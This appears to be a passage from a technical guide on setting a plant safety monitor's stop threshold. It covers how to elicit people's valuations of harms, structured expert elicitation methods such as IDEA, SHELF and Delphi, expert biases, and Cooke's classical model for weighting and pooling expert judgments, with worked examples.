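The two methods can give different values even when the same people use both. In *The time horizon matters* (Matza, Boye and colleagues, 2015), members of the British public valued descriptions of hip arthritis lasting ten years. In the study's first phase, 34 people gave the moderate form an average of 0.85 in the standard gamble and 0.76 in the time trade-off.

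Suppose a fault would leave one worker in that condition for ten years. The worker would lose 0.15 × 10, or 1.5, quality-adjusted life years by the standard gamble and 2.4 by the time trade-off. Suppose also that stopping the process would completely prevent the injury, and that the company counts each stop as a loss of 0.2 quality-adjusted life years. The threshold for stopping is then 0.2/1.5, or 13%, with the standard gamble and 0.2/2.4, or 8%, with the time trade-off. If the chance of a fault is 10%, the monitor stops the process only if the builder used the time trade-off.

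The gap was narrower in the second phase, where 101 other people gave averages of 0.77 and 0.74, which would put the two thresholds at 8.7% and 7.7%. The values also depended on the length of the imagined illness. When the first group considered the rest of their expected lives instead of ten years, their standard-gamble value for moderate arthritis fell from 0.85 to 0.76, as large a change as switching methods had made.

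Each method measures something besides the harm. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* points out that a standard gamble also reflects a person's attitude to risk, and that a time trade-off also reflects how they value later years against earlier ones. People who dislike gambling with their lives will insist on a high chance of full health before accepting the gamble, which makes the illness look milder than they feel it is.

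### Asking for the threshold itself

A builder could skip these steps and ask an operator: "At what chance of a real fault would you be equally willing to stop the process and to let it run?" An answer of 25% implies that $B$ is three times $C$. If the builder had estimated nine times, the difference is worth discussing. The operator may think that a stop works less well than the engineers do, or may mind lost production more. The builder can't tell which from the answer alone, so it is better for checking the other estimates than for replacing them.

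Some researchers calculate the threshold from how much regret people expect to feel. Regret here means the emotion, not the value lost through a wrong estimate. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* argues that standard gambles and time trade-offs are slow, hard to understand and prone to bias, and recommends rating scales instead. It concedes that nobody has shown any one technique to be best. A person marks on one scale how much they would regret failing to act against a real threat, and on another how much they would regret acting needlessly. Marks of 90 and 30 give a threshold of 30/(90 + 30), or 25%.

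Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested this with 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, and six invented cases. They told participants the threshold that follows from published benefits and harms, but thresholds based on the participants' own regret matched their choices slightly better. That difference could be due to chance. A model that combined the two thresholds did best. This is some evidence that the scales capture what drives people's decisions, though a builder may not want a machine to copy all of those influences.

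### When two methods give different weights

When there are several kinds of harm, the builder needs a weight for each. *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* (Whichello, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of getting such weights from 459 Dutch people with diabetes. The weights were for seven features of glucose monitors, including cost, accuracy and the chance of skin irritation.

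In *swing weighting*, participants ranked the features by how much they valued improving each one from its worst level to its best. The top improvement got 100 points, and they scored the others against it. In the *discrete choice experiment*, they repeatedly chose between devices with different combinations of features, and the weights came from a statistical model fitted to their choices.

Cost had the largest weight in both methods, and accuracy the second largest. But the largest weight was 14.9 times the smallest in the choice experiment and only 1.4 times in swing weighting. Cost ranged from €25 to €250 a month, and accuracy ranged from an error of up to 0.6 units to no more error than a finger-prick test. If every euro counts equally, the full improvement in accuracy is worth about €62 a month using the choice experiment's weights and about €212 using those from swing weighting. A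 similar difference in the weight on injuries could move the monitor's threshold from 10% to about 3%.

Whichello and colleagues prefer the choice experiment, which participants also found easier. They note that swing weighting let people score everything highly without making trade-offs, and more than 55% of participants gave at least two features the same score. Disagreement between people probably also brought the averages closer together. When the researchers calculated weights from the rankings alone, using a formula that gives each person's first choice about 18 times the weight of their last, the averages still differed only 1.5-fold. A builder who looks only at average weights could miss this disagreement.

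A wider spread does not prove that the weights are accurate, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. The choice experiment also always listed accuracy first and cost last, and these two features ranked highest. Swing weighting showed the features in random order.

### Why weights ignore the range

Suppose a manager says that injuries are "four times as important" as lost production. At a plant where the worst fault injures ten people and the longest stop lasts 100 hours, a builder might take this to mean that ten injuries count as much as 400 hours of lost production, or 40 hours each. At a second plant, the longest stop is also 100 hours, but the worst fault injures one person. If the builder reuses the same weight there, one injury counts as much as 400 hours, ten times as much as at the first plant, even though the manager's view hasn't changed.

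The weight should shrink when the range of injuries does, so that the value of an injury stays constant. People tend to shrink it too little or not at all. In two experiments in Fischer's (1995) *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, direct ratings of importance did not change with the range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people did adjust their weights, but by less than the theory requires.

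A likely reason is that a question about "importance" sounds general. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) suggests that people already have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to change their answer when the list of options changes. The manager may have been thinking of industrial injuries in general, not of either plant.

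Questions that mention specific amounts produce better weights. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight in the analytic hierarchy process* compared four methods and found that swing weights and trade-offs responded to the range more than direct ratings did. But trade-offs have their own bias, as Fischer found that they gave more weight to the most important feature than the other methods did. The monitor would be safest asking a question that leaves out importance, such as "How many hours of lost production would you accept to prevent one broken arm?" The answer doesn't depend on the worst case at any particular plant.

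### Whose values should count

Practice differs on who should answer such questions. In *A framework for the recursive risk-ranking of foodborne zoonotic threats*, experts supply the weights for four kinds of impact, including public health. Assessments of new medical treatments often use the general public's answers instead. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, which concerns an inherited skin disease, takes its values from time trade-offs made by members of the British public.

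The argument for asking the people affected what an outcome is worth is that they will live with it. *Benefits, harms and evidence* argues that nobody can judge what counts as a benefit or a harm without the opinion of the person being offered the treatment. An engineer who knows how a valve fails has no special insight into how bad it is to lose a hand. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, want a clear line between experts' estimates and value judgments, and think experts deserve a role in decisions only as far as they have something to offer. Even for estimates, they consider special trust in experts plausible only where the causes are local and well understood.

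One reason to ask experts is that most people know little about the outcomes. Hoffmann and Del Mar (2014), in *Our naive optimism about medical care*, report that most people overestimate the benefits of medical treatment and underestimate its harms. An experienced safety engineer or nurse has seen the results of accidents that most workers have only imagined. The people affected may also be too many to ask, or impossible to identify in advance, as with contaminated food. Their answers also depend on who is asked. In one comparison in *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble*, 46% of non-caregivers would give up some lifespan to avoid a certain illness, compared with 23% of caregivers.

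The argument from ignorance is about facts, and the builder can answer much of it by giving people the experts' estimates before asking what they value. The argument from practicality is stronger. If experts have to stand in for the people affected, the builder should record the experts' weights separately from their estimates, so that others can replace the weights later.

No method of asking will settle a conflict between groups. Suppose injuries account for 60 of the monitor's 100 units of severity, at a weight the company chose, and the workers would count each injury double. Under the workers' weight, severity rises to 160 units and the threshold falls from 10% to about 6%. The two sides then disagree only about alarms that fall between those two thresholds, and the plant's staff can check its log to see how often such alarms occur.

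## Choosing and questioning the experts

An engineer can still give a bad answer to a clear question if they are overconfident, remember only the last accident or would prefer to keep the process running. A builder who asks only one engineer has little chance of noticing these errors. A planned elicitation therefore involves several people, who answer in private, compare their answers and then answer again.

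### Recruiting the experts

Several experts usually do better than one because some of their errors cancel out, but this only works if the errors differ, as with the fleet of machines. Engineers who trained together and work at the same plant may well make the same mistakes, so the builder should also look for an operator, someone from the vessel's manufacturer, an insurer who has paid for such accidents, and engineers from other plants.

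Reputation is a poor guide to who will estimate well. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef and later compared the predictions with measurements. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants recommended men as experts more than twice as often as women, which may partly reflect how many men work in the field. But women did better at giving ranges that were meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The typical woman's ranges contained it 81% of the time and the typical man's 61%, though the women's ranges were also somewhat wider.

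Experts still need to know the subject. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers planning trials for rare diseases to recruit 10 to 20 people, preferably from outside the trial. Hemming and colleagues found that groups of five to nine did as well as all their participants combined. They recommend recruiting 10 to 12 per group, because about a quarter of their participants dropped out.

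People with strong opinions may be the most eager to take part. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest recording why others decline, and cite a trial that chose its experts at random. If several maintenance engineers refuse to join the monitor's panel because they expect managers to ignore high figures, the remaining answers may be too low. Those who join should declare, before they answer, what they would gain or lose from a high or low figure.

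### From the first answer to the final one

Jiang and colleagues split the organising work into four roles. A problem owner decides which quantities to ask about and recruits the experts, a coordinator oversees the process, a facilitator leads the session, and an analyst processes the answers. One person can fill more than one role, but the monitor's builder should probably let somebody else lead the discussion, because a builder who hopes for a particular figure can easily steer the experts towards it.

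Before the session, two independent people who know the subject check the questions for ambiguities. The organisers also put together a dossier of existing evidence, which for the monitor could include repair bills, records of past faults and the manufacturer's tests of the vessel. The experts then practise the format on an unrelated question, such as tomorrow's noon temperature.

In the session, each expert first writes down an estimate in private. The analyst plots the estimates without names, because people might otherwise give too much weight to a senior colleague's answer. The facilitator asks why the answers differ and keeps anyone from dominating the discussion. Jiang and colleagues generally find 15 minutes enough to discuss two quantities. The experts then answer again in private, and only these second answers count.

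Somebody should record the experts' reasons for their estimates as well as the numbers. Suppose an engineer's estimate of 100 units assumes that a relief valve will open. If the plant later removes that valve, whoever maintains the monitor can see from the notes that the estimate is out of date.

### Overconfidence

Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes studies in which people gave ranges they were supposedly 95% sure of, but sometimes only 65% of those ranges contained the truth. This may be because some people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it, while others want to look knowledgeable. O'Hagan also notes that researchers may unintentionally pick questions with surprising answers, which would make people look more overconfident than they are.

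Another cause is that people find it hard to tell small probabilities apart. O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long a taxi journey to Heathrow Airport might take. Some were first asked for a time they were 95% sure the journey wouldn't exceed, and others for a time they were "almost sure" it wouldn't. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes, as if 95% just meant "very likely". This was one small sample, so the result is only suggestive.

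If an engineer says the loss is between 90 and 110 units, the monitor's threshold falls between 9.1% and 11.1%, and the builder would conclude that few alarms are in doubt. But if the engineer's knowledge supports only a range of 60 to 180 units, the right decision is uncertain for every alarm between 5.6% and 16.7%. A narrow range may also leave out rare but very large losses, which makes the average loss look smaller than it is.

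### The four-step question

A format called the four-step question is meant to reduce overconfidence. It is part of IDEA, an elicitation procedure whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For the monitor, the builder could reuse the earlier question about the stuck cooling valve, but ask for the company's average loss over many such faults. The engineer then answers four questions:

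1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The word "average" is there because, as Hemming and colleagues point out, the format doesn't specify what a best estimate is. Suppose nine faults in ten cause a loss of 80 units and the tenth causes a loss of 280. The most likely loss is 80 units, which gives a threshold of 12.5%, but the average is 100 units, which gives the correct threshold of 10%.

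Experts choose their own level of confidence, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. If an expert gives a lowest value $l$, a highest value $u$, a best estimate $b$ and a confidence of $m$, Hemming and colleagues calculate the range for a confidence of $j$ as

$$l' = b - (b-l)\,\frac{j}{m}, \qquad u' = b + (u-b)\,\frac{j}{m}.$$

Suppose an engineer gives a best estimate of 100 units and is 60% confident that the true value lies between 70 and 160. Converting this to an 80% range increases the distance from the best estimate to each end by a third, giving a range of 60 to 180 units. This is a rough correction. If the engineer's uncertainty followed a normal distribution, each distance should grow by about half, so the converted range would be too narrow. Hemming and colleagues use the formula because it is simple, and they tell experts to change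 the converted range if it doesn't match what they believe.

Asking experts for the extremes before their best estimate keeps that estimate from pulling the extremes inwards. Experts also only have to judge their confidence in a range they have already given, rather than work out what an 80% range would be. Hemming and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the researchers converted the ranges afterwards. Most other parts of the procedure have less direct experimental support.

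### Anchoring

People who have just seen a number tend to make estimates too close to it, an effect called *anchoring*. O'Hagan demonstrated this by asking about 180 people on ten training courses how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Each person gave the probability that the number was above 8 million and the probability that it was above 2 million, in random order. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both, on average.

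An old hazard report could have the same effect on the monitor. If the report lists the loss from a fault as 40 units, an engineer who would otherwise have said 100 might say 70, which would raise the threshold to 14%.

An expert's first answer can also anchor their next one. Jiang and colleagues warn that this can happen when experts estimate outcomes both with and without a treatment. Suppose an engineer correctly says that a fault causes 100 units of harm if the process keeps running, and the true harm with a late stop is 50. If the engineer stays too close to the first figure and says 65, $B$ falls from 50 to 35 and the threshold rises from 17% to 22%.

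The dossier of evidence may also anchor the experts. Jiang and colleagues send it out before the session to save time. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back past data until the discussion, because their participants seemed to stay close to the data included in the questionnaire. Neither group compared the two approaches. For the monitor, the builder could easily ask for first estimates before handing out the dossier, and then see how much the evidence changed each engineer's estimates.

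### Availability

Experts rely too heavily on events that come to mind easily, a tendency called *availability bias*. Recent and dramatic events are easy to remember, as are those an expert was involved in. An engineer who helped clean up after an explosion may overestimate the loss from a typical fault, while one who has seen only minor leaks may underestimate it.

Something like this seems to have happened in the reef study. For one question, participants estimated how many of a set of southern reefs would show bleaching, which happens when stressed corals lose their colour. News of widespread bleaching broke while they were still answering, and their estimates rose. Many of the reports were about the warmer northern reefs, so they had limited relevance. Some increase may still have been sensible, so the size of the bias is hard to judge.

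A dossier listing every past fault at similar plants, including those that cost little, should help reduce the bias. This is inferred from how the bias works, not from an experiment that measured the improvement.

### Answers from people with an interest

Experts who gain from a low or high figure may skew their estimates towards it. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, call this *motivational bias* and warn that it can also affect experts who have no formal conflict of interest. For example, they may overestimate the chance of the outcome they hope for.

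A production manager who receives a bonus for output has a reason to play down faults and exaggerate the cost of stopping. If the manager puts the loss from a fault at 70 units and the cost of a stop at 15, the threshold rises from 10% to 21%. A company that sells safety equipment has the opposite interest. If its expert says a fault would cost 200 units, the threshold falls to 5%. Averaging their estimates doesn't guarantee a fair figure, because one may exaggerate more than the other.

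Anonymous answers protect junior engineers from pressure, but they hide which experts have a conflict of interest. The facilitator should keep a private record of names so that the analyst can calculate the threshold with and without those experts' answers. The conflicts probably matter little if the two thresholds are close, but a large difference gives the builder a good reason to recruit more outsiders.

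### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Organisers rarely need to invent a procedure, since several published ones exist. The table compares three of them.

| Step | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | experts answer alone | experts answer alone | experts answer alone |
| 2 | they see an anonymous summary of all the answers | they see all the answers and discuss them | they see anonymous answers and discuss them |
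| 3 | they revise alone, often several times | the group agrees on one set of probabilities | they revise alone, once |
| 4 | the answers converge, or the analyst combines them | the facilitator fits a distribution to the agreed answers | the analyst combines the answers |

The MIT study of AI risks used the Delphi method, in which experts never talk to each other. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*, a 2015 review, lists reduced social pressure as one of the method's major strengths. But experts may move towards the middle without learning why they disagreed. Suppose three engineers estimate the loss at 60 units because they assume a relief valve will open, and two estimate it at 200 because they assume it won't. Unless the organisers pass on the reasons, all five might drift towards 120 and nobody would think to check the valve. There is also no fixed rule for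 when to stop. Soares and colleagues report that studies have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus, though the European Food Safety Authority's version avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. Experts first describe their own uncertainty, for example by giving the values that divide the possible losses into four equally likely parts. In the "roulette" method, they place chips in bins for different ranges of loss. The choice of bins can affect the answer. When O'Hagan asked people how many medals China would win at the next Olympics, they gave "fewer than 60" an average probability of 7.7% as one category and 10.4% when it was split in two. The sample was small, but a builder who splits large losses into many bins could raise the severity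 estimate in the same way.

The group then discusses the answers and agrees on probabilities, such as the chance that the loss exceeds 150 units. If the members can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. That lets an engineer accept a joint answer without giving up a personal opinion. The discussion may bring together facts that no single engineer knew, but a forceful person can dominate it, and the wish to agree can make the final range too narrow. Soares and colleagues say that this step requires an experienced facilitator, whereas SHELF's developers think an untrained one can do a competent job by following their documents carefully.

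IDEA also includes a discussion, but its purpose is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts answer alone afterwards, so they can still disagree, and the combined range can reflect their disagreement.

Soares and colleagues found little or no empirical evidence for preferring one of these approaches to another, so the choice is mostly practical. SHELF suits a plant whose engineers can spend a day in one room with a good facilitator. IDEA also works by video call or email. Delphi makes most sense when there are many experts or when they would be afraid to contradict each other.

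### IDEA on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and colleagues ran the reef study entirely by conference call and email, over five weeks. They asked 14 questions about the coming months, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish (which eat coral) divers would count on a certain reef. They could score only 13 of the questions, because the authorities changed how they recorded stranded turtles during the study. After the 76 participants sent in their first estimates, the researchers divided them at random into eight groups and sent each group a plot of its members' anonymous answers. The groups exchanged comments through the facilitator for ten days, and 58 people stayed for the second round.

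| Typical group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the group's 80% range contained the truth | 9 of 13 (69%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| Width of the range, as a share of the span of all answers | 20% | 20% |
| Error of the best estimate (0 is perfect) | 0.031 | 0.027 |

The ranges became slightly better calibrated without becoming wider, but the gain was only one more question in 13. Averaging participants' estimates reduced error more than revising them did. In the first round, before any discussion, the typical participant's error was 0.042, about 0.01 higher than the typical group's. The second round lowered the group's error by only about 0.004.

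Participants were reluctant to change their minds. They typically revised three of their 13 best estimates, and about two-thirds of these changes brought them closer to the truth. When a group's average moved, it improved only 52% of the time. The study had no control group that answered twice without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the questions.

The discussion was most valuable for catching large mistakes. One participant first predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey and corrected this to 0.6 after seeing the group's answers. The true figure was 0.14. A similar mistake could badly distort the monitor's estimate. If nine engineers estimate 100 units and the tenth enters 10,000 by mistake, the average is 1,090, and the monitor would stop the process whenever the chance of a fault was above 0.9%.

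### Estimating risks from AI

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues use IDEA to estimate how much AI models add to the damage from cyberattacks. They break down a year's damage into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the probability of success at each step of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these quantities without AI, drawing heavily on past incidents, then ask experts how AI would change them.

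Each quantity depends on how capable the AI model is, so the experts estimate it for about five levels of ability. Each level corresponds to the hardest task the model can solve in a standard test. For example, the experts might estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware with a model that can solve a specific coding task but nothing harder. They answer in the four-step format.

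An expert giving four numbers for each of 20 quantities at five levels would have to supply 400 numbers per round. Murray and colleagues therefore let experts answer in their own time over a longer period, and one risk model can still take up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the researchers skip some quantities that AI could hardly change, such as probabilities already above 85% without it. They also bring in skilled forecasters to question the experts' reasoning, because security specialists may have little practice with probabilities.

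Smaller questions are easier to answer, but errors in the answers multiply when the estimates are combined. If experts overstate the probability of each of five steps by a fifth, the calculated chance of a successful attack is about 2.5 times too high. Murray and colleagues also warn that experts may picture different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so the combined estimate may not correspond to any realistic attack.

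In one test, researchers gave a security expert 12 probabilities to review, after deliberately falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging about anchoring, because the expert didn't just accept the numbers provided. But the test involved only one person, and it isn't evidence that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

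The method also shares a weakness with the monitor's four-step question. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average, not how much individual attacks vary. If a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage, the method will probably underestimate the total, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme cases separately. Similarly, if a loss of 5,000 units would bankrupt the plant's owner, the builder should ask separately how likely that loss is.

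### When the experts don't know

Discussion can correct a mistake only if somebody on the panel has reason to doubt it. Suppose the manufacturer's data sheet overstates the strength of the vessel. If all ten engineers rely on it and estimate the loss at about 40 units, the facilitator has no disagreement to ask about, and the second round will probably produce similar estimates.

A badly framed question can go unnoticed in the same way. Two of the reef questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked them. Hemming and colleagues noticed because the answers varied so widely, and they clarified both before the second round. If every participant had shared the same misreading, the plots would have looked normal.

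Sometimes nobody has the relevant experience. Soares and colleagues give the example of a new virus, where experts may have seen too little to suggest even a useful range for infection rates. When no expert has used a treatment, Jiang and colleagues recommend asking only about patients on the existing treatment. The trial's analysis should then start from almost no assumption about the new treatment.

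If a plant switched to a coolant that nobody has worked with, its engineers could still estimate the cost of a stop, but not the harm from a leak. If the loss could be anywhere from 20 to 1,000 units, the monitor's threshold could be anywhere from 50% to 1%. A laboratory test of the coolant would then be more useful than questioning the experts again.

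## Scoring the experts and combining their answers

After a well-run elicitation, the monitor's builder may still have ten different ranges from ten engineers. The builder could weight them all equally, or test the engineers on questions with checkable answers and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method for weighting experts by their test results is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s.

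### Seed questions

In the classical model, experts answer every question with three numbers. There should be a 5% chance that the true value is below the first number, an even chance that it is below the second, and a 5% chance that it is above the third. Answers to the four-step question also work once the analyst converts them to 90% ranges and uses the best estimate as the middle value.

Some of the questions are *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, but the experts don't. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seed questions that ask for predictions in the experts' own field. For example, the builder might ask what valve faults at similar plants will cost next month, then check the answers against the bills. Their second choice is past results from unpublished records or predictions from a neighbouring field,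 and their last is past results from a neighbouring field. Seed questions should have the same format as the real ones, and they shouldn't just test memory. Early guidance recommended eight to ten, but Hanea and Nane want at least 15.

### The two scores

The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares $e_1$ to $e_4$, and the shares that actually fall in an expert's bins $o_1$ to $o_4$. The mismatch between them is

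$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{4} o_k \ln\frac{o_k}{e_k}.$$

The *calibration score* is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose stated chances were exactly right would get a mismatch at least this large through bad luck. With $M$ seed questions, the score is roughly the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $2MD$. A score near 1 means the results fit the expert's stated chances well, and a score near 0 means bad luck alone would rarely produce such a large mismatch.

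An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so a second score rewards concentrated answers. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that covers everybody's answers, and finds the share $r_k$ of it that each of the expert's bins takes up. The *information score* is the average over all questions of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} e_k \ln\frac{e_k}{r_k}.$$

This is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the background range.

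Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts with a calibration score below a cut-off get no weight. The cut-off can be the familiar 0.05, but analysts often try several and keep the one whose combined answer does best on the seed questions. With a cut-off, experts score best in the long run by stating what they really believe.

### Two engineers and ten questions

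Suppose two engineers answer ten seed questions about percentages, such as how often a relief valve opened during last year's faults. The background range is 0 to 100. The first engineer typically answers 30, 50 and 70, and the second typically answers 40, 50 and 60.

| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each bin, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch $D$ | 0.044 | 0.751 |
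| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The second engineer is twice as informative, but six of the ten true values fell outside that engineer's ranges. Experts' calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds or more, while their information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few, so an expert's weight depends mostly on calibration.

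If the first engineer puts the monitor's $B$ at 90 and the second puts it at 270, equal weights give 180 and an action threshold of 5.3%. The performance weights give about 91 and a threshold of 9.9%.

Different outcomes on two questions could change this result. If one fewer true value had fallen below the second engineer's ranges and one fewer above them, the counts would be 2, 3, 3 and 2. The calibration score would rise to 0.10 and the weight to 20%, and the threshold would fall to 7.3%. The engineer would then pass a cut-off of 0.05, even though four of the ten true values would fall outside ranges meant to miss only one in ten.

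Small differences in the calibration score mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges for ten questions and differed only in four middle values. One expert's middle values for those four questions were exactly right. The method counts an exact hit as falling in the lower middle bin, so this expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83. Hanea and Nane say nobody should call the second expert much better calibrated. But the weights are proportional to the scores, so if the two were equally informative, the expert with four perfect answers would get 32% of the weight and the other 68%.

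### How real experts have scored

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 studies that governments, companies and other organisations had commissioned since 2006. The topics included volcanoes, airport safety and invasive fish. Of the 320 experts who took part, 227 had a calibration score below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. If all had been perfectly calibrated, about one in 20 would have scored below 0.05.

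These specialists were answering questions from their own fields, so a builder shouldn't assume that an engineer's 90% range will contain the true value 90% of the time. Still, most panels included somebody reliable, since the best-calibrated expert scored above 0.05 in all but seven studies.

Combining experts' answers helps a lot, whatever the weights. Hanea and Nane plot the scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006, and 73% are below 0.05. They also plot the scores of 222 combined answers, a third of them equally weighted, from 74 studies, and only about 7% are below 0.05. When overconfident experts disagree, mixing their narrow ranges produces a wider one that is more likely to contain the truth.

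### Performance weights against equal weights

When Colson and Cooke scored the combined answers on the seed questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. This comparison favored performance weights because the same questions had determined them. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the result on the remaining 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least that many studies would be about one in a thousand.

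An update, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), covers 49 studies and 516 experts. In 42 of the 49 studies, performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights. Equal weights were better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 on the held-out questions against 0.43 for performance weights, but performance weights had the higher product because their answers were more concentrated. A builder who mainly wants to avoid ranges that leave out the truth could reasonably prefer equal weights.

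Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but not when they extended the analysis to 40. Cooke objects that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question.

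Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts were more skilled than others or just luckier. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real people's answers. If skill made no difference, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This is good evidence that experts differ in skill, though it doesn't prove that any particular set of weights is right.

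### Cost and unstable weights

Cooke co-wrote both of the large comparisons, so an application by another team is useful. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) used the classical model to score the 58 remaining participants in the Great Barrier Reef study. Only 23 scored above 0.05. For the typical group, performance weights gave about the same calibration as equal weights and somewhat narrower ranges. The researchers tested the weights on the same 13 questions they had used to set them, so even this modest gain may be overstated. They conclude that performance weights can help but do not guarantee improvement.

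They also had trouble finding seed questions. Although the reef is closely monitored, few events there would produce data within three to six months. Questions about past events avoid the wait, but experts working from home may look up the answers. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes time, and say the hardest part is finding analysts who understand it well enough to explain it to the experts and the client.

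The weights can also be very unstable. One study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one set. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general, but not the weights of a particular study.

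If every expert does very badly on the seed questions, the classical model can give all the weight to the least bad one. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are much better in that case. For a monitor with a small budget, it makes sense to start with equal weights and pay for seed questions only if the experts' answers lead to clearly different thresholds.

### The pooling rule

Even when experts are weighted equally, analysts still have to choose how to combine their estimates. Hemming and colleagues list the arithmetic mean, median, geometric mean and harmonic mean as options, and note that analysts rarely test their choice.

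Suppose three experts put the monitor's $B$ at 30, 90 and 270. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the third expert says 2,700 instead.

| Rule | Combined $B$ | Threshold | Combined $B$ with 2,700 | Threshold with 2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic mean | 130 | 7.1% | 940 | 1.1% |
| median | 90 | 10% | 90 | 10% |
| geometric mean | 90 | 10% | 194 | 4.9% |
| harmonic mean | 62 | 13.8% | 67 | 13.0% |

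When the chance of a fault is 8%, the monitor stops the process if the builder combined the experts' original answers using the arithmetic mean, but lets it run if the builder combined the same answers using the median.

If the builder thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is correct, because the expected gain from stopping depends on the average of the possible values of $B$. If the experts tend to be wrong by some factor, as often too high as too low, the geometric mean is a better estimate of the median of $B$, though the average of $B$ would still be somewhat higher.

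Taking the median protects against slips, such as an extra zero, but it also discards the estimate of a lone expert who has noticed something the others missed. At a 5% chance of a fault, letting the process run saves 5 units on average if $B$ is 90 and loses about 126 if $B$ is 2,700. The builder should ask the third expert to explain the 2,700 before choosing a rule that discards it.

Ranges need even more care, because averaging their lower ends and their upper ends can produce a range that no expert considers likely. Suppose one engineer is 90% sure that the loss from a fault is between 40 and 60 units, and another is 90% sure that it is between 180 and 220. Averaging the ends gives 110 to 140, which both consider very unlikely. Mixing the two probability distributions keeps both possibilities. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends produced a calibration score below 0.05 in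 18 of the 33 studies.

Averaging the experts' answers instead of mixing their distributions also makes single estimates worse. Cooke and colleagues compared predictions with the true answers to the seed questions across their 49 studies. A plain average of the experts' medians typically missed by about 1.3 times as much as the median of an equally weighted mix of their distributions, and by about 1.6 times as much as the median of a performance-weighted mix. A builder without seed questions can still get part of the benefit by mixing the distributions with equal weights.

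### Harms without a track record

Seed questions are hardest to find for the harms that matter most. A plant may have records of hundreds of small leaks but none of a burst vessel. The builder can test engineers on the cost of leaks, but someone who judges leaks well may know little about explosions. Hanea and Nane mention a study of a parasite that had recently appeared in a new species of oyster. No data existed on that combination, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. That was sensible, but Hanea and Nane say that nobody yet knows how well experts' skill carries over to a related subject.

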